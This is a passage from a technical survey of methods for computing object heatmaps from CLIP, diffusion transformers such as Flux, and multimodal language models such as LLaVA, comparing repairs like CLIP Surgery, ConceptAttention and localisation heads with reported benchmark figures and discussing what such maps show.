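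Other groups have seen the problem too. In *SCLIP*, Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) gave CLIP a photograph of a flamingo in water and ten candidate labels. CLIP picked the right labels but swapped their places, marking the bird as water and the water as flamingo. In *RA-ClipScore*, Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP's original patch tokens with object outlines in the COCO photo collection and found an IoU of 0.093. The IoU was 0.457 for tokens that skipped the mixing of patches in the last attention layer.

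### Where the wrong scores come from

CLIP's training matches only the whole-image vector with the text, so it never corrects the final outputs at the patch positions. It shapes the patch tokens in earlier layers only through their effect on the CLS token. The training objective therefore doesn't penalize CLIP for storing the evidence for "dog" at a lawn position instead of the dog's.

This explains why patch outputs need not match the text, but not why they should be inverted rather than random. Li and colleagues attribute the inversion to the attention step. The query and key of a patch come from two different learned matrices, so a patch need not attend to patches that resemble it. For the highest-scoring patch in each map, they measured how much of its last-layer attention fell on the object. With CLIP's own attention, few examples passed the thresholds they tried. If a lawn patch takes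 in information from the dog while the dog's patches take in information from the lawn, the lawn patch will score higher for "dog".

Wang and colleagues' pictures of the last layer suggest a slightly different fault. Many patches in the same image have similar attention maps, so each patch gathers a similar mixture of the whole scene. This works for summarising the image, but it blurs the differences between places.

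The second cause concerns specks of high score scattered over irrelevant parts of the picture. Li and colleagues compared the maps for labels that were present with the map for an empty string, and found much the same specks in both. An empty string names nothing, so they concluded that these scores come from features common to all classes. CLIP has to recognise a vast range of things, and only a few of its features respond to any one of them. The remaining features still contribute to the cosine similarity. (Some patches have abnormally long output vectors and draw attention for every text, which is a related fault with its own literature.)

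In 2022, Li and colleagues had first attributed the inversion to pooling, the step that combines the patches into one vector. They froze CLIP, trained new final projections with three kinds of pooling and measured the contrast. It was −13.86 with attention pooling, −4.11 with plain averaging and 16.67 with max pooling, which takes the largest value of each feature. Switching to DINO, an image encoder with much cleaner attention, did not fix the inversion. In *CLIP Surgery for Better Explainability with Enhancement in Open-Vocabulary Tasks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead attributed it to the query and key matrices, partly because attention can be changed in a finished model without retraining. The two accounts may be compatible, because training with averaging constrains only the total across patches, so attention can still move evidence from one patch to another.

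### How CLIP Surgery works

CLIP Surgery uses only CLIP's existing weights, without further training. It makes three changes to how CLIP computes patch vectors and compares them with text.

First, it replaces query-key attention with value-value attention. The attention weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j* now depends on how well their value vectors match:

A(i, j) = softmax over j of (s · vᵢ·vⱼ)

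where *s* is a scaling factor. Each patch then receives the weighted sum of the value vectors, as before. A patch normally matches itself best and similar patches next, so a dog patch mostly collects from the dog.

Second, this new attention runs on a separate path. When Li and colleagues replaced the attention in only the last layer, the contrast on the Pascal Context dataset rose to 29.13. When they replaced it in several layers, the contrast fell to −7.73, because each layer then received inputs unlike those it was trained on. They therefore left the original network unchanged and added a second path, which starts with the patch tokens at the seventh block. From there on, the second path adds each block's value-value attention output, computed from the tokens on the original path. This brought the contrast up to 32.30.

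The second path skips the feed-forward layers. Li and colleagues compared each layer's output at the CLS token with the text for labels present in the image. The last feed-forward layer's output had a cosine similarity of only 0.12, well below the similarity between CLIP's image vector and the text for absent labels. A map made from feed-forward layers alone had a contrast of −4.28, compared with 34.32 for the full method with attention alone.

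The third change subtracts the features that all labels share. In simplified form, it subtracts a patch's mean score across all the labels from each of its scores. Suppose a patch on a dog scores 0.27 for "dog", 0.21 for "cat" and 0.18 for "car", while a background patch scores 0.30 for all three. The background patch has the higher raw score for "dog". The means are 0.22 for the dog patch and 0.30 for the background patch, so after the subtraction their "dog" scores are 0.05 and 0. The real method uses a weighted mean, which gives more influence to labels that match the whole image well.

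The subtracted map therefore depends on the other words in the list. If "puppy" were added to the example and also scored 0.27 on the dog, the object patch's mean would rise to about 0.23 and its score for "dog" would fall to about 0.04. When the list has only one phrase, there is nothing to average, so Li and colleagues subtract the features for an empty string instead.

Subtraction alone corrects the inversion in this small example, but not in CLIP itself. On Pascal Context, subtraction without the new attention left the contrast at −18.20, slightly worse than the original −16.73. The new attention and second path brought it to 31.15, and adding subtraction brought it to 34.32. So the background's lead must come largely from evidence specific to the word, which subtracting a shared mean cannot remove. This supports the view that attention has put information about the dog in the wrong place,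 and implies that shared features are responsible mainly for the specks.

### Related repairs and a rival diagnosis

Several other repairs also change how patches attend to one another, mostly in the last layer. Wang and colleagues point out that MaskCLIP's use of value vectors amounts to making every patch attend only to itself. Their method, SCLIP, adds together two kinds of attention, one matching queries with queries and the other matching keys with keys.

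*ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes the main fault to the last layer's residual connection. The paper separates that layer's output into what the residual connection carries forward and what the attention step adds. On the COCO-Stuff dataset, the full patch vectors scored a mean IoU of 4.4, the attention part alone scored 11.6, and the residual part scored almost zero. In the residual part, a few features have very large values at most positions, so the vectors all point in nearly the same direction and cosine similarity barely distinguishes them. ClearCLIP removes the last layer's residual connection and feed-forward network, and its attention step compares queries with queries.

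The difference matters most in the larger encoder, where the residual part is much longer relative to the attention part. The figures below are Lan and colleagues' averages over five datasets. They measure segmentation, in which each patch gets the label that matches it best, so they can't be compared with the single-label IoU scores above.

| Method | Attention in the last layer | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
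|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | query-key | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| MaskCLIP | each patch to itself | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| SCLIP, as rerun by Lan and colleagues | query-query plus key-key | 35.2 | 23.6 |
| ClearCLIP | query-query, no residual or feed-forward part | 37.5 | 34.5 |

*Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* (Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2024) proposes a similar design, NACLIP. It matches keys with keys and adds a bonus for nearby patches, since they often show the same thing. It too drops the last residual connection and feed-forward step. Both groups tested the two kinds of change separately on ViT-B/16, so their diagnoses can be compared.

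| Change to the last layer | Lan and colleagues, five datasets | Hajimiri and colleagues, eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| New attention only | 27.3 | 27.9 |
| Residual and feed-forward parts removed only | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Both | 37.5 | 39.4 |

The two changes recover about the same amount, and together they do better than either alone, so neither misdirected attention nor the residual connection fully explains the problem. CLIP Surgery partly addresses both, because its second path leaves out everything the original attention and feed-forward layers add to the patch tokens after the seventh block. That may be why it still works well on ViT-L/14.

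Newer methods build on these. *ResCLIP* (2024) further modifies the last layer's attention and improves SCLIP, ClearCLIP and NACLIP when added to them. *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) offers a single framework for CLIP and its close variants that requires little extra computation.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to SigLIP. The main experiments behind CLIP Surgery, SCLIP and NACLIP use OpenAI's CLIP models, and ClearCLIP adds OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained in the same way. Li and colleagues warn that CLIP Surgery may not suit models without these faults. SigLIP also combines its patches by attention pooling, which produced inverted maps in the 2022 experiment, but SigLIP 2 has extra training on location that could prevent them. Before applying a repair, a user can check whether the maps are inverted by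 computing the contrast score on a few dozen photographs with outlined objects. If the maps already mark the object, flipping them would make them mark the background, and replacing the attention might not help.

### Does a repaired map explain the original answer?

CLIP's score for a photograph comes from the original network, while a CLIP Surgery map comes from the second path. Zhao and colleagues object that changing the architecture makes an explanation harder to interpret. Cui and Fan raised much the same objection to Zhao and colleagues' own method, Grad-ECLIP, which merges the attention heads.

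Li and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that their second path adds no weights and leaves CLIP's original output unchanged. They criticise competing methods that need extra layers or fine-tuning, on the grounds that these no longer explain the original CLIP. An unchanged output guarantees that the repair does not harm CLIP's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the second path draws on the same patches as the path that produced the score.

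An experiment by Wang and colleagues strengthens this doubt. They replaced the query and key matrices in SCLIP's attention with a single random matrix, and the mean IoU on VOC was still 57.1, against 59.1 with CLIP's learned matrices. Hajimiri and colleagues made attention depend only on the distance between patches, not on their content, and this change alone raised their average from 13.6 to 25.9. In the original network, the learned query and key matrices determine how much each patch contributes to the CLS token, so a map that hardly changes when random numbers replace those matrices can't show what each patch contributed.

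Zhao and colleagues also tested the maps by restoring or deleting a photograph's pixels in the order the map ranked them. CLIP Surgery did about as well as Grad-ECLIP when they restored pixels, but poorly when they deleted them. They explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first pixels deleted are not the ones that most affect CLIP's score. This is a serious problem for explaining the score, though it is harmless for locating an object.

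The unrepaired map is no better an explanation than the repaired one. It comes from the original network, but it is computed from final patch outputs that don't contribute to the score. An inverted map is not evidence that CLIP relies on the background, although Li and colleagues' statement that CLIP tends to focus on the background can be read that way. Some models do use the background, but showing this takes a different kind of test.

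The repairs recover information that was already in the patches. They use the same value vectors that the CLS token draws on in the last layer, and the random-matrix result suggests that these vectors already distinguish the dog from the lawn. This is enough to locate the dog, but not to check which parts of the image produced the score.

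## Computing heatmaps from diffusion transformers

An image generator has to put each thing named in the prompt somewhere in the picture, so its internal features may show where. Researchers first made heatmaps for individual words by adding up cross-attention weights in U-Net generators. ConceptAttention, a method for the newer diffusion transformers, compares the outputs of attention instead. It locates objects much better than cross-attention in the same model, and it also works on photographs.

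### Cross-attention maps from U-Net generators

*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the attention weights that Stable Diffusion 2.0 already computes to find which parts of a generated image each word of the prompt influences most. It avoids gradients because they would need a separate backward pass for every pixel at every step of generation. It also avoids changing the input and observing the result, because even minor changes produced very different images.

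In each cross-attention layer of the U-Net, every image position divides its attention among the words of the prompt. The weights for one word form a grid, and the grids differ in size because the layers work at different resolutions. Their method, DAAM (short for diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges every grid to the size of the image and adds them all up:

Dₖ(x, y) = Σ Fₖ(x, y), summed over time steps, layers and heads

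where Fₖ is an enlarged grid for word *k*. To turn the map into an outline, the software keeps every pixel that reaches a set fraction of the map's highest value. A fraction of 0.4 generally worked best.

Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from captions in the COCO collection and outlined the objects named by the nouns by hand. DAAM's mean IoU against these outlines was 60.7, compared with 21.1 for marking the whole image and 71.6 for CLIPSeg, a model trained on outlined objects. On average, human raters judged the maps for verbs and adjectives about "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

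The maps were less distinct when a prompt named two things of the same kind, such as "a giraffe and a zebra". The two words' maps then overlapped with a mean IoU of 0.467, compared with 0.229 for unrelated pairs such as a cake and a bus. Stable Diffusion also drew both things less often for pairs of the same kind, in 52% of the images compared with 61%. When the IoU of the two maps was 0.6 or more, at most 36% of the images contained both things.

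Heatmaps for adjectives extend well beyond the objects they describe. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the scene. Tang and colleagues replaced the adjective while holding the cross-attention maps fixed, which keeps the layout the same. With "metallic" the shed turned grey, and with "wooden" it turned wooden. The broad map therefore matched the adjective's effect on the image, even though the adjective described only the shovel.

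DAAM maps can also change little when the word changes. Bilgiç et al. applied DAAM to photographs and compared maps for the object shown with maps for something absent. The mean IoU with the object was 65.71 for the right word and 59.49 for the wrong one. They attribute this to similarity between word vectors. If a map depends linearly on the text vector, the map for "cat" contains a copy of the map for "dog", multiplied by the cosine between the two words' vectors. Their fix removes what a word's key vector shares with a list of related words, but for DAAM this lowered the wrong word's mean IoU only to 59.03.

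Part of the trouble may come from averaging all heads equally, as DAAM does, regardless of what each responds to. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead identifies the heads most responsive to a given kind of visual concept and favours them.

### How ConceptAttention works

A U-Net uses the same word vectors in every layer, but an MM-DiT updates them from layer to layer along with the image. To map a word that is not in the prompt, a user would have to add it, which would change the image. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using extra text tokens that attend to the image but cannot alter it.

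The user supplies a list of words, such as "duck", "lake" and "sky". T5, the text encoder that Flux uses for prompts, turns each word into a starting vector, its concept token. In every layer, the method computes a query, key and value for each concept token with the matrices that the model already uses for prompt text, so it needs no training. Each concept token then attends to the image patches and to the other concept tokens:

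o_c = softmax(q_c · [k_x, k_c]ᵀ) [v_x, v_c]

Here *x* stands for the image patches, *c* for the concepts, and the square brackets join two sets of vectors into one. The image and prompt tokens carry on as before, attending only to each other:

[o_x, o_p] = softmax([q_x, q_p] · [k_x, k_p]ᵀ) [v_x, v_p]

where *p* stands for the prompt. No concept key or value appears in the second formula, which is why the picture stays exactly the same whatever words are on the list. The concept tokens then go through the rest of the layer as prompt tokens would, including the residual connection and the feed-forward network, and enter the next layer in the form it expects.

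To make the map, the method takes the dot product of each patch's attention output with each concept's attention output, and applies a softmax over the concepts:

score(i, c) = exp(oᵢ · o_c) / Σ_c′ exp(oᵢ · o_c′)

Each patch's scores for all the listed words add up to 1. The final heatmap averages these scores over layers. Flux has 18 layers that keep separate streams for text and image, and Helbling and colleagues average over the last 10.

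A cross-attention map would compare queries with keys instead. Judging from the formulas, comparing outputs might work better because a concept's output is a weighted mixture of value vectors, many of them from the image. If the token for "duck" attends mostly to the duck, its output is made largely of the duck's value vectors. A patch on the duck that attends to the rest of the duck mixes mostly the same vectors, so the two outputs match even if the patch's own key was a poor match for the word.

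### Photographs and the choice of noise level

Flux expects a noisy image, so a photograph needs some preparation. The generator's own encoder compresses it into a grid of numbers x₀, and the software mixes in random noise ε:

z = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

The software mixes the photograph with an amount of noise set by t, which ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The model processes the mixture, and the software collects the attention outputs. An intermediate amount of noise gave better maps than the cleanest images, which Helbling and colleagues had expected to work best. They settled on step 500 of 1,000, an equal mixture of photograph and noise.

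They don't explain this result, but it likely follows from how generators work. Heavy noise leaves too little of the photograph to match with a word. When there is almost no noise, the model only has to refine details, which may require little information about what each region shows. Halfway through, the layout is still visible but the model has to reconstruct the objects. *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from video generators about the effect of heavy noise. At the noisiest steps, the maps were blurred and showed watermark-like patterns that were not in the video. The maps changed little after roughly the first 15 of 50 steps, so avoiding heavy noise may matter more than finding the exact midpoint.

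### What the tests found

Helbling and colleagues tested the parts of the method on ImageNet-Segmentation, the same outlined photographs that Gandelsman and colleagues used for CLIP. The table gives the mean IoU for each kind of vector.

| Vectors compared | Without softmax over concepts | With softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys (cross-attention) | 49.91 | 59.90 |
| Values | 29.81 | 29.68 |
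| Attention outputs | 64.95 | 71.04 |

Attention outputs beat cross-attention even without the softmax, so their advantage doesn't come only from normalizing scores across words. Value vectors did badly, although the best repairs for CLIP are based on them. Flux has separate value matrices for text and image, and these don't necessarily produce comparable vectors.

The mean IoU fell from 71.04 to 61.96 when concept tokens could attend to the image but not to each other, and to 34.85 when they could attend only to each other. Helbling and colleagues suspect that attention between concept tokens helps them become more distinct and less redundant.

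Photographs with several kinds of object are a harder test, because a map has to separate the named object from other objects as well as the background. Helbling and colleagues used 1,449 photographs from VOC and gave each patch the label with the highest score.

| Method | Model | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 86.99 | 51.39 |
| TextSpan (the split by head and patch) | CLIP | 73.84 | 38.10 |
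| Cross-attention | Flux | 79.52 | 27.04 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 62.89 | 10.97 |

The two Flux rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same model and differ only in how the heatmaps are computed from it. Comparisons with the other rows also reflect differences between models. This labelling method penalizes maps whose overall level varies from word to word, because a word that scores high everywhere is assigned to every patch. That may have contributed to DAAM's very low score. ConceptAttention also came first in the single-object comparison on ImageNet-Segmentation.

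Two details of the procedure limit how well these scores apply to everyday use. First, each concept has to be a single T5 token, so Helbling and colleagues shortened labels such as "Maltese dog" to "dog". Second, according to *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, the original protocol gives Flux an artificial prompt that names the concepts. Unlike the concept tokens, these prompt words can affect the image tokens. That paper's own tests use an empty prompt by default, which is safer for finding out what the model recognises unaided.

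### The forced choice among the listed words

The softmax divides each patch's score among the words on the user's list, even if none of them fits. Suppose a photograph shows a duck, a lake and a wooden jetty, but the list contains only "duck" and "lake". A patch on the duck has dot products of 5 with "duck" and 4 with "lake". A patch on the jetty matches neither word well and has dot products of 1 and 0. The softmax depends only on the differences between a patch's dot products, so both patches score 0.73 for "duck". Suppose the user then adds "jetty", which has a dot product of 4 with the jetty patch and 0 with the duck patch. The jetty patch's score for "duck" drops to 0.05, while the duck patch's score stays at 0.73.

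Helbling and colleagues add background words such as "grass" and "sky" to every list to account for the rest of the picture. In *AnchorDiff*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that ConceptAttention's mean IoU on ImageNet-Segmentation with Stable Diffusion 3 was 68.75 with background words and 54.71 with the target word alone. The right background words depend on the scene, so a user who doesn't know what else is in the photograph may get a worse map.

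Adding words can also make the maps worse. Jun and colleagues point out that a patch may show both "leg" and "walking", but the softmax lowers the score for one when the score for the other rises. The supplement to *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* gives a similar example, "person" and "man", which would dilute each other's maps. A region could then look pale for "man" only because "person" was on the list. Since concept tokens also attend to one another, the list can affect a map even before the softmax. A published ConceptAttention map should therefore include the full list of words, and a user can check a result by running it again with a few words added or removed.

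### Sharper outlines and words for motion

Softmax does not reliably separate things that look alike. Zhang and Zhang built a set of 1,272 images showing two or three similar things, such as an apple, a tomato and an orange, and found that the heatmap for one often highlighted the others too. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, about 26% of ConceptAttention's total score on the annotated objects fell on the wrong objects.

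The AnchorDiff method uses the concept token only to pick a starting point, the patch to which the token gives the most attention. This patch lay on the right object about 90% of the time. The method then spreads the score from that patch to others with similar patterns of attention over the image. This reduced the share on the wrong objects to about 12% and raised the mean IoU, measured only on the objects, from 39.97 to 68.85. However, a wrong starting patch can put the whole map on the wrong object, and a single starting patch may miss a second matching object, such as another apple on the other side of the picture.

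Jun and colleagues use a similar idea for video, where a user may want to locate "walking" as well as "dog". For each frame, their method compares queries with keys to find the patch that best matches the word. In a test on objects, this patch was on the correct object about 95% of the time. The method then maps how similar each patch's attention output is to that of the best-matching patch. Because this step compares patches with each other, it doesn't need a list of competing words.

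For motion words, the method also selects attention heads. Motion makes frames differ, so Jun and colleagues look for heads whose outputs for different frames form clearly separate clusters, and keep the top five in each chosen layer. They call the average over these heads an interpretable motion-attentive map, or IMAP.

They tested IMAP on 504 real video clips covering 150 kinds of motion. OpenAI's o3-pro model graded the maps from 0 to 1 on five criteria, including whether they marked the right place and the right moment. On the video generator CogVideoX-5B, IMAP averaged 0.62, ConceptAttention 0.45 and cross-attention 0.36. Timing was the weakest point, at 0.48 for IMAP. The timing grades are also the least certain, because the correlation between o3-pro and five human observers was 0.75 for the average grade but only 0.44 for timing. Keeping three or ten heads per layer instead of five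 lowered IMAP's average to 0.49.

Both methods use the word to choose one starting patch per image or frame, then use the model's grouping of patches to determine the map's shape. A crisp outline is therefore good evidence that the model treats the duck as one object, but only the starting patch provides evidence that this object matches the word "duck".

IMAP's failures show that a bright region may be only weak evidence that a concept appears there. In one generated video, an egg was supposed to fall off a desk and break. It never broke, but the map for "breaking" still highlighted the egg. In another, someone outside the frame was supposed to throw a snowball at a fox, and the map for "throwing" highlighted the fox.

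### What a concept map is evidence of

A ConceptAttention map shows where the generator's features match a word better than they match the other words on the list. It can't show that the word caused those pixels, because the method is designed to keep concept tokens from affecting the image. An image generated from the prompt "a mallard" could produce a clean map for "duck", even though "duck" wasn't in the prompt.

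If Flux's heatmap for "duck" perfectly fits the duck in a photograph, this shows that Flux has features that distinguish the duck from the lake. The heatmap contains no information about a separate network that labels the photograph "waterbird".

Cross-attention maps of the prompt words seem closer to a causal account, since the image tokens draw on those words. But *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in some recent generators, most of the attention from image to text goes to template tokens, the fixed formatting text that surrounds every prompt. These tokens initially contain little information about the particular prompt. In the early layers, the image tokens take in information from the prompt words, and the template tokens then pick up the object's identity from the image tokens. Interventions confirmed that the template tokens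 maintain this identity in the deeper layers. A late-layer map for "duck" in such a model could therefore be faint even though the word caused the duck to appear.

High attention to a token is an equally unreliable sign that the token affects what the picture shows. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, suppressed the most-attended token at each step of generation in Stable Diffusion 3, using 553 prompts. The images matched their prompts as well as before, but they changed about six times as much as when the researchers masked the same number of random tokens. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Flux.1, where discouraging attention to the most-attended tokens lowered scores for image quality and prompt matching by only 0.19% on average. To find out what a prompt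 word contributed, a user has to change the word and generate the image again, as Tang and colleagues did with the rusty shovel.

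## Computing heatmaps from multimodal language models

In a multimodal language model, the attention weights from one token of the question or answer to the image tokens form a heatmap. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model used in much of this research, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so each text token yields 1,024 heatmaps. Most are useless for locating what the text names, but a few locate it about as well as models trained to draw bounding boxes.

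### Reading a map from one head

LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into a 24 by 24 grid of image tokens and places these 576 tokens before the question. To make a heatmap, software takes the query of one text token from one attention head in one layer, computes its attention weights, keeps the 576 weights for the image tokens and arranges them in the grid.

The softmax also covers the text, so the 576 image weights add up to less than 1. A head that puts 0.95 of its weight on text still produces a map from the remaining 0.05, and that map looks as vivid as any other once software rescales the colours.

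Each token in LLaVA-1.5 attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the image tokens stay the same whatever the user asks. The phrase therefore affects the heatmap only through the query.

Fast implementations of attention such as FlashAttention don't return the attention weights. *FOCUS* (2025) therefore uses a similarity map instead of an attention map, computing the cosine similarity between the tokens for the object's name and the image tokens.

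### Choosing the text token

The concept word itself is the simplest choice. In "Is the duck near the jetty?", the tokens for "duck" and "jetty" each give their own map. When a name consists of several tokens, *ActiveScope* (2026) combines their maps. However, a token contains no information about the words after it, so in "the duck that is diving", the token for "duck" contains nothing about diving.

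The last token of the prompt can draw on the whole phrase, even if it is only a full stop. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes its heatmap from that token. This gives a single map for the whole prompt, so the paper uses the individual nouns instead to locate several things.

Heatmaps can also be computed for individual words in the model's answer. *Token-level Response-visual Attention Guidance for Multimodal LLMs Knowledge Distillation* (Jang, 2026) gives examples in which attention fits tightly around a bird's body as the model generates "bird" and spreads over the background as it generates "water". Averaging over the whole answer would blur these differences. This method only produces heatmaps for words that the model writes.

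Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, compared attention from prompt tokens with attention from answer tokens. They had four models write the coordinates of a box around a described object, ranked the attention heads by their attention to the correct region, and switched off the top 20. Accuracy fell further and more consistently when the ranking used attention from the answer tokens. Heads that rank highly by attention from the prompt may therefore matter less when the model writes its answer.

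The wording of the question also affects the maps. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied nine models that answered counting questions with a single digit. Naming the object in the question activated some attention heads that stayed inactive for a general question, while drawing a box on the picture changed little.

### Finding the heads that localise

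Kang and colleagues found that averaging all the heads into one map gives a sparse and noisy result. For example, suppose three heads each put 0.3 of their weight on a duck, while the other 1,021 put no weight on the duck and 0.02 each on the same patch of sky. In the average, the duck gets less than 0.001 and the sky patch about 0.02. This is a realistic risk because some image patches, called visual attention sinks, draw attention whatever the text.

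Kang and colleagues instead look for localisation heads, which consistently mark the object the text describes. They use 1,000 random pairs from the training set of RefCOCO, which matches photographs with short phrases that identify objects in them. They exclude the first two layers, which are known to work differently from the rest.

A head must first give enough attention to the image. Each head's score is the sum of the attention weights from the last prompt token to all the image tokens, averaged over the 1,000 pairs. Most heads score low, so the threshold is the point where the curve of sorted scores bends most sharply. For LLaVA-1.5-7B this is 0.24, so the image must receive at least 24% of the token's attention on average.

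The attention must also be compact, which they measure by spatial entropy. Software marks the patches whose weights are above the map's mean and groups marked patches that touch, even at a corner, into blobs. If Pₙ is blob *n*'s share of all the marked patches, the entropy is

H = −Σ Pₙ ln Pₙ

A single blob has a share of 1, so its entropy is 0. Two blobs of 8 and 2 patches have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 0.50. Ten isolated patches give about 2.30. (Kang and colleagues state that the measure runs from 0 to 1, but this formula exceeds 1 with three equal blobs.)

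For each image-text pair, the method selects the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that give enough attention to the image. It then ranks the heads by how often they are selected. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 ranks first and head 13 of the same layer ranks second.

This procedure doesn't use the object's true position, so a compact blob has an entropy of 0 whether it falls on the duck or the sky. Counting over many photographs removes heads that are compact only occasionally, but a head that marked the same corner of every picture could still rank high. *Gaze Heads* (2026) describes a further filter in the released code for heads whose attention concentrates on the bottom row of the image, which suggests that such heads do occur.

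Low entropy alone can't show that a head follows the text, so the argument depends on a separate check against outlined objects. Kang and colleagues computed the IoU between each head's thresholded map and the true outline, and found that heads chosen more often also had higher IoU, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. Anyone who applies the method to a new model should repeat this check.

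Their comparison of selection rules supports this. The figures below are the percentage of objects that LLaVA-1.5-13B located correctly in RefCOCO's validation set.

| Criterion | Same three heads for every photograph | Heads chosen anew for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image only | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Low entropy only | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Both | 87.2 | 67.4 |

Choosing heads separately for each photograph lowers accuracy by about 20 points, probably because some heads form a neat blob in the wrong place.

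### From three maps to a box

To get a box, Kang and colleagues lightly smooth the maps of the three highest-ranked heads, add them together and keep the patches above the mean. They draw a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents, around each remaining region. The box is the smallest rectangle that encloses the largest hull. If they need the object's outline instead, they give this box to SAM, a segmentation model.

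Adding more heads doesn't always help. Across ten models, the average overlap with the true outlines was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five.

A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. On RefCOCO's validation set, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 86.5% with this method. Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned to write box coordinates, reached 87.0%. ReCLIP, which uses CLIP to choose among boxes that another model proposes, reached 45.8%.

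LLaVA needed no further training for this result, but Kang and colleagues suspect that its original training included box coordinates. Even so, on RefCOCOg, which has longer descriptions, the boxes that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote as coordinates were correct only 2.92% of the time, while those derived from its localisation heads were correct 82.3% of the time. The model can evidently contain accurate information about an object's location without using it in the answer.

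The maps can also reveal confusion between objects. Given a row of bananas and the phrase "third from right", LLaVA-1.5-13B chose the wrong banana, and a localisation head had marked both the third and the fourth. But the box procedure keeps only one region, so it hides this ambiguity and may miss the second of two matching objects.

### Do these heads affect the answer?

Park, Choi and colleagues also tested whether models depend on the heads that locate objects. Across eleven models, switching off the 20 heads they had selected using answer tokens lowered box accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while switching off 20 random heads had little effect. Switching off Kang and colleagues' localisation heads, which they tested in four of the models, lowered accuracy much less than switching off the heads they had selected themselves. A head's attention can therefore show where an object is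 even if the model doesn't need that head to write the object's position.

Part of the reason may be that attention weights leave out the value vectors. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, studied how models answer questions about one of several images. For each head, they measured whether its attention favoured the right image, and whether a small trained network could identify that image from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 on both measures. The models' answers depended most on heads that did well on both. The study tested whole images, so the overlap could differ for patches within one image.

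In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) intervened on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 and found that locating an object and recognising it share some early processing but depend on largely distinct heads. A localisation head could therefore trace the duck perfectly while other heads determine whether the model calls it a duck. The important heads were in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL, so head numbers don't transfer between these families. Park, Yu and colleagues and Park, Choi and colleagues both found that they can transfer between models built on the same language model.

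### Dividing by a neutral prompt

Relative attention removes the patterns that a map would show for any question, so the heads can be averaged. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, average the attention from the token that starts the answer over the heads in each layer. They then run the model again with the prompt "Write a general description of the image." and divide the first map by the second, patch by patch.

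If a patch on a street sign gets 0.004 of the attention for a question about the sign and 0.001 for the neutral prompt, its relative attention is 4. A patch of sky that gets 0.1 both times scores 1. The division can also mislead. A patch that goes from 0.00001 to 0.0001 scores 10 despite receiving almost no attention, and an object that dominates the general description may look faint when the question is about it.

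*ActiveScope* uses the same kind of division with the tokens of the object's name. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) also contrasts a run that includes the question with one that doesn't, and argues that simply removing patches with very high attention can discard useful evidence.

The method also works for some models whose bridging network doesn't preserve the image grid. For BLIP-2, Zhang and colleagues multiply the answer's attention to each condensed image token by that token's attention to the original patches. Kang and colleagues left such models to future work.

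Zhang and colleagues tested relative attention on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. In most layers of four models, the region containing the answer received more relative attention than an average region of the same size. This held similarly for correct and incorrect answers. The map can therefore highlight the right region when the answer is wrong, because the model can locate text that it can't read. When the answer filled less than 0.5% of the picture, adding a close-up of the region a person had marked raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 39.4% to 70.0%.

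A program can use relative attention to choose the close-up automatically. It slides windows of several sizes over the map, finds the position with the highest total attention for each size, and chooses the window whose total differs most from those of its neighbours. Adding this crop to the input raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on all of TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2%. Averaging all layers instead of selecting one gave 55.5%, so the choice of layer mattered little here.

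### Token activation maps

A token activation map (TAM) uses a multimodal language model's final vectors instead of its attention weights. To choose its next word, the model compares its latest text vector with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind CLIP Surgery, applies the same comparison to the final vectors at the image positions. If Fᵢ is the final vector at patch *i* and w is the learned vector for "fork", the patch's raw score is Fᵢ · w, with negative values set to zero.

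Earlier words interfere with this map. If the model has already written "plate", the raw map for "fork" may highlight the plate too. TAM therefore subtracts a weighted average of the maps for earlier words, giving more weight to words more relevant to "fork" and leaving out earlier uses of "fork" itself. A scaling factor, fitted by least squares, determines how much to subtract.

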